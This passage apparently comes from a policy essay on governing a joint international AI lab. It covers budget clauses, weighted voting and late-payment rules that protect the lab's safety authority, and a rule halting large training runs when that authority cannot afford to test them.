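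| Members agree the budget three years ahead, adding a year each time | A wasteful authority could take three years to shrink |
| An outside trustee holds a $250 million reserve, and late dues refill it first | A quarter of the price of one large training run |
| The authority sends its own request to the members, receives its money every quarter without the director's approval and hires its own staff | The director cannot include it in a hiring freeze |
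| The authority may match the lab's pay for similar jobs | $30 million a year if the lab raises pay by 20 per cent |
| The authority controls 5 per cent of computing capacity, half of it permanently and half on demand | $300 million a year, already in its budget, and delays to the lab's work |
| Members that pay more than 60 days late lose access to new models unless they agree a payment plan | A large payer might leave the lab |
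| The lab starts no large run that the authority cannot afford to test | About $11 million a day in idle computing if all large runs stop |
| Cutting the budget or changing these clauses needs three-quarters of the members, who must also pay three-quarters of the dues | A few members can protect an authority that deserves a cut |
| Outside experts review the authority's work and costs every three years | Perhaps $5 million a review, and more people with access to secrets |

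The clause on salaries is more important than its position in the table may suggest. If the lab raised pay by 20 per cent and the authority's staff budget stayed at $150 million, the authority could match the new salaries only by cutting its staff from 300 to 250. If it didn't match them, its best inspectors might leave to work for the lab.

The clause on late payment follows Curl's suggestion that an AI organization could suspend benefits such as compute and model evaluations. The clause should make allowances for countries that cannot pay. During Greece's debt crisis, CERN suspended the country's fees under a new payment plan instead of expelling it. The threat of suspension would be much weaker against a country that hosts the machines, because it might be able to keep using the models after the lab told it to stop.

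### Choosing the vote

Petropoulos and colleagues propose tying voting power partly to how much each country invests and requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions. These rules may be sensible for building a data centre, but they could let the largest funders cut the safety authority's budget with little support from other countries.

Suppose the lab has ten members. One pays 30 per cent of the dues, another pays 20 per cent, and the other eight pay 6.25 per cent each. If cutting the safety authority's budget required two-thirds of the votes, and votes were weighted in proportion to dues, the two largest payers could make the cut with the support of three small members. If each country had one vote instead, seven small members could make the cut while paying less than half of the dues.

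The proposed clause requires three-quarters by both measures. The two large payers would then need six small members to cut the authority's funding, and the small members could not cut it without the largest payer. However, the largest payer could block a cut by itself, perhaps because the authority had been lenient with its projects. The outside reviews would not remove that veto, but they would make a bad authority harder to defend.

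The voting rule works only if the budget continues when the members fail to agree. Otherwise a country could block the renewal instead of seeking a vote to cut the budget, as the United States blocked the WTO's budget. Increases should need only a simple majority, within a limit. Without a limit, small members could vote for large increases paid for mostly by other countries, and a large payer might respond by withholding all its dues. A limit of 10 per cent a year, above whatever the formula provides, would allow for some new work without inviting that response.

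A change to any of these clauses should also take effect a year after the vote, so that the authority could finish any investigation under way before losing money. The delay would make mistakes in the charter take a year longer to fix, but the members could still add money quickly.

None of this stops a country from leaving. Petropoulos and colleagues point to CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding before they can withdraw. A joint AI lab could ask for the same. That would make the safety authority's income more reliable, but it might put off governments unsure what the technology will look like in seven years.

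### If the money runs out

The rule against untested runs gives the lab its strongest reason to want a working safety authority. New York will soon apply a similar idea to AI companies, barring them from developing advanced models unless they have paid for their oversight. Inside a joint lab, the rule would also have to cover compute, since inspectors can't test anything without machines, even if their salaries are fully funded.

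Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints offer a practical way to tie the lab's training to the authority's funding. If the authority could not afford the next test, a training run already under way would continue to its next checkpoint and pause there. The lab would not start new large runs or give models access to more systems. Smaller experiments could continue. Security and the monitoring of models already in use could also continue, because stopping them would make the lab more dangerous.

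The director has a good financial reason not to underfund the authority. Stopping all four large runs would leave about $11 million of computing idle each day, unless the lab found other work for the machines, while the whole authority costs less than $1.4 million a day.

But the rule could also let a hostile member stop the lab. A country with its own AI companies might want a joint rival to fail, and could withhold its dues until the authority ran out of money. In the example, the floor and the reserve would prevent a payer with 30 per cent of the dues from doing this for at least two and a half years, if the number of training runs stayed the same. If a payer with 60 per cent withheld its dues, the lab would have only $4 billion. The authority would still get its $400 million because it has the first claim on cash, but the lab would probably be cancelling training runs it could not afford.

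The authority could also misuse the rule by claiming to be short of money whenever it wanted to stop a run it had no other grounds to refuse. The trustee who holds the reserve should therefore decide whether the rule applies, based on the agreed cost of each test and the money and machines available. If a new kind of model needed a more expensive test, outside experts could approve a higher figure. Their review might delay a run by a few weeks, and they would sometimes misjudge the cost.

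The hardest case is a funding shortage during a race. MacAskill wants an international project to have a monopoly on AGI, by law or in practice. With a monopoly, a few weeks' delay would not help a competitor. But a joint lab with rivals would face pressure to suspend the rule each time it fell behind. Its members could allow an exception by the same three-quarters vote, but each exception should cover one named run, expire after 30 days and require the members to publish which tests the authority had not done.
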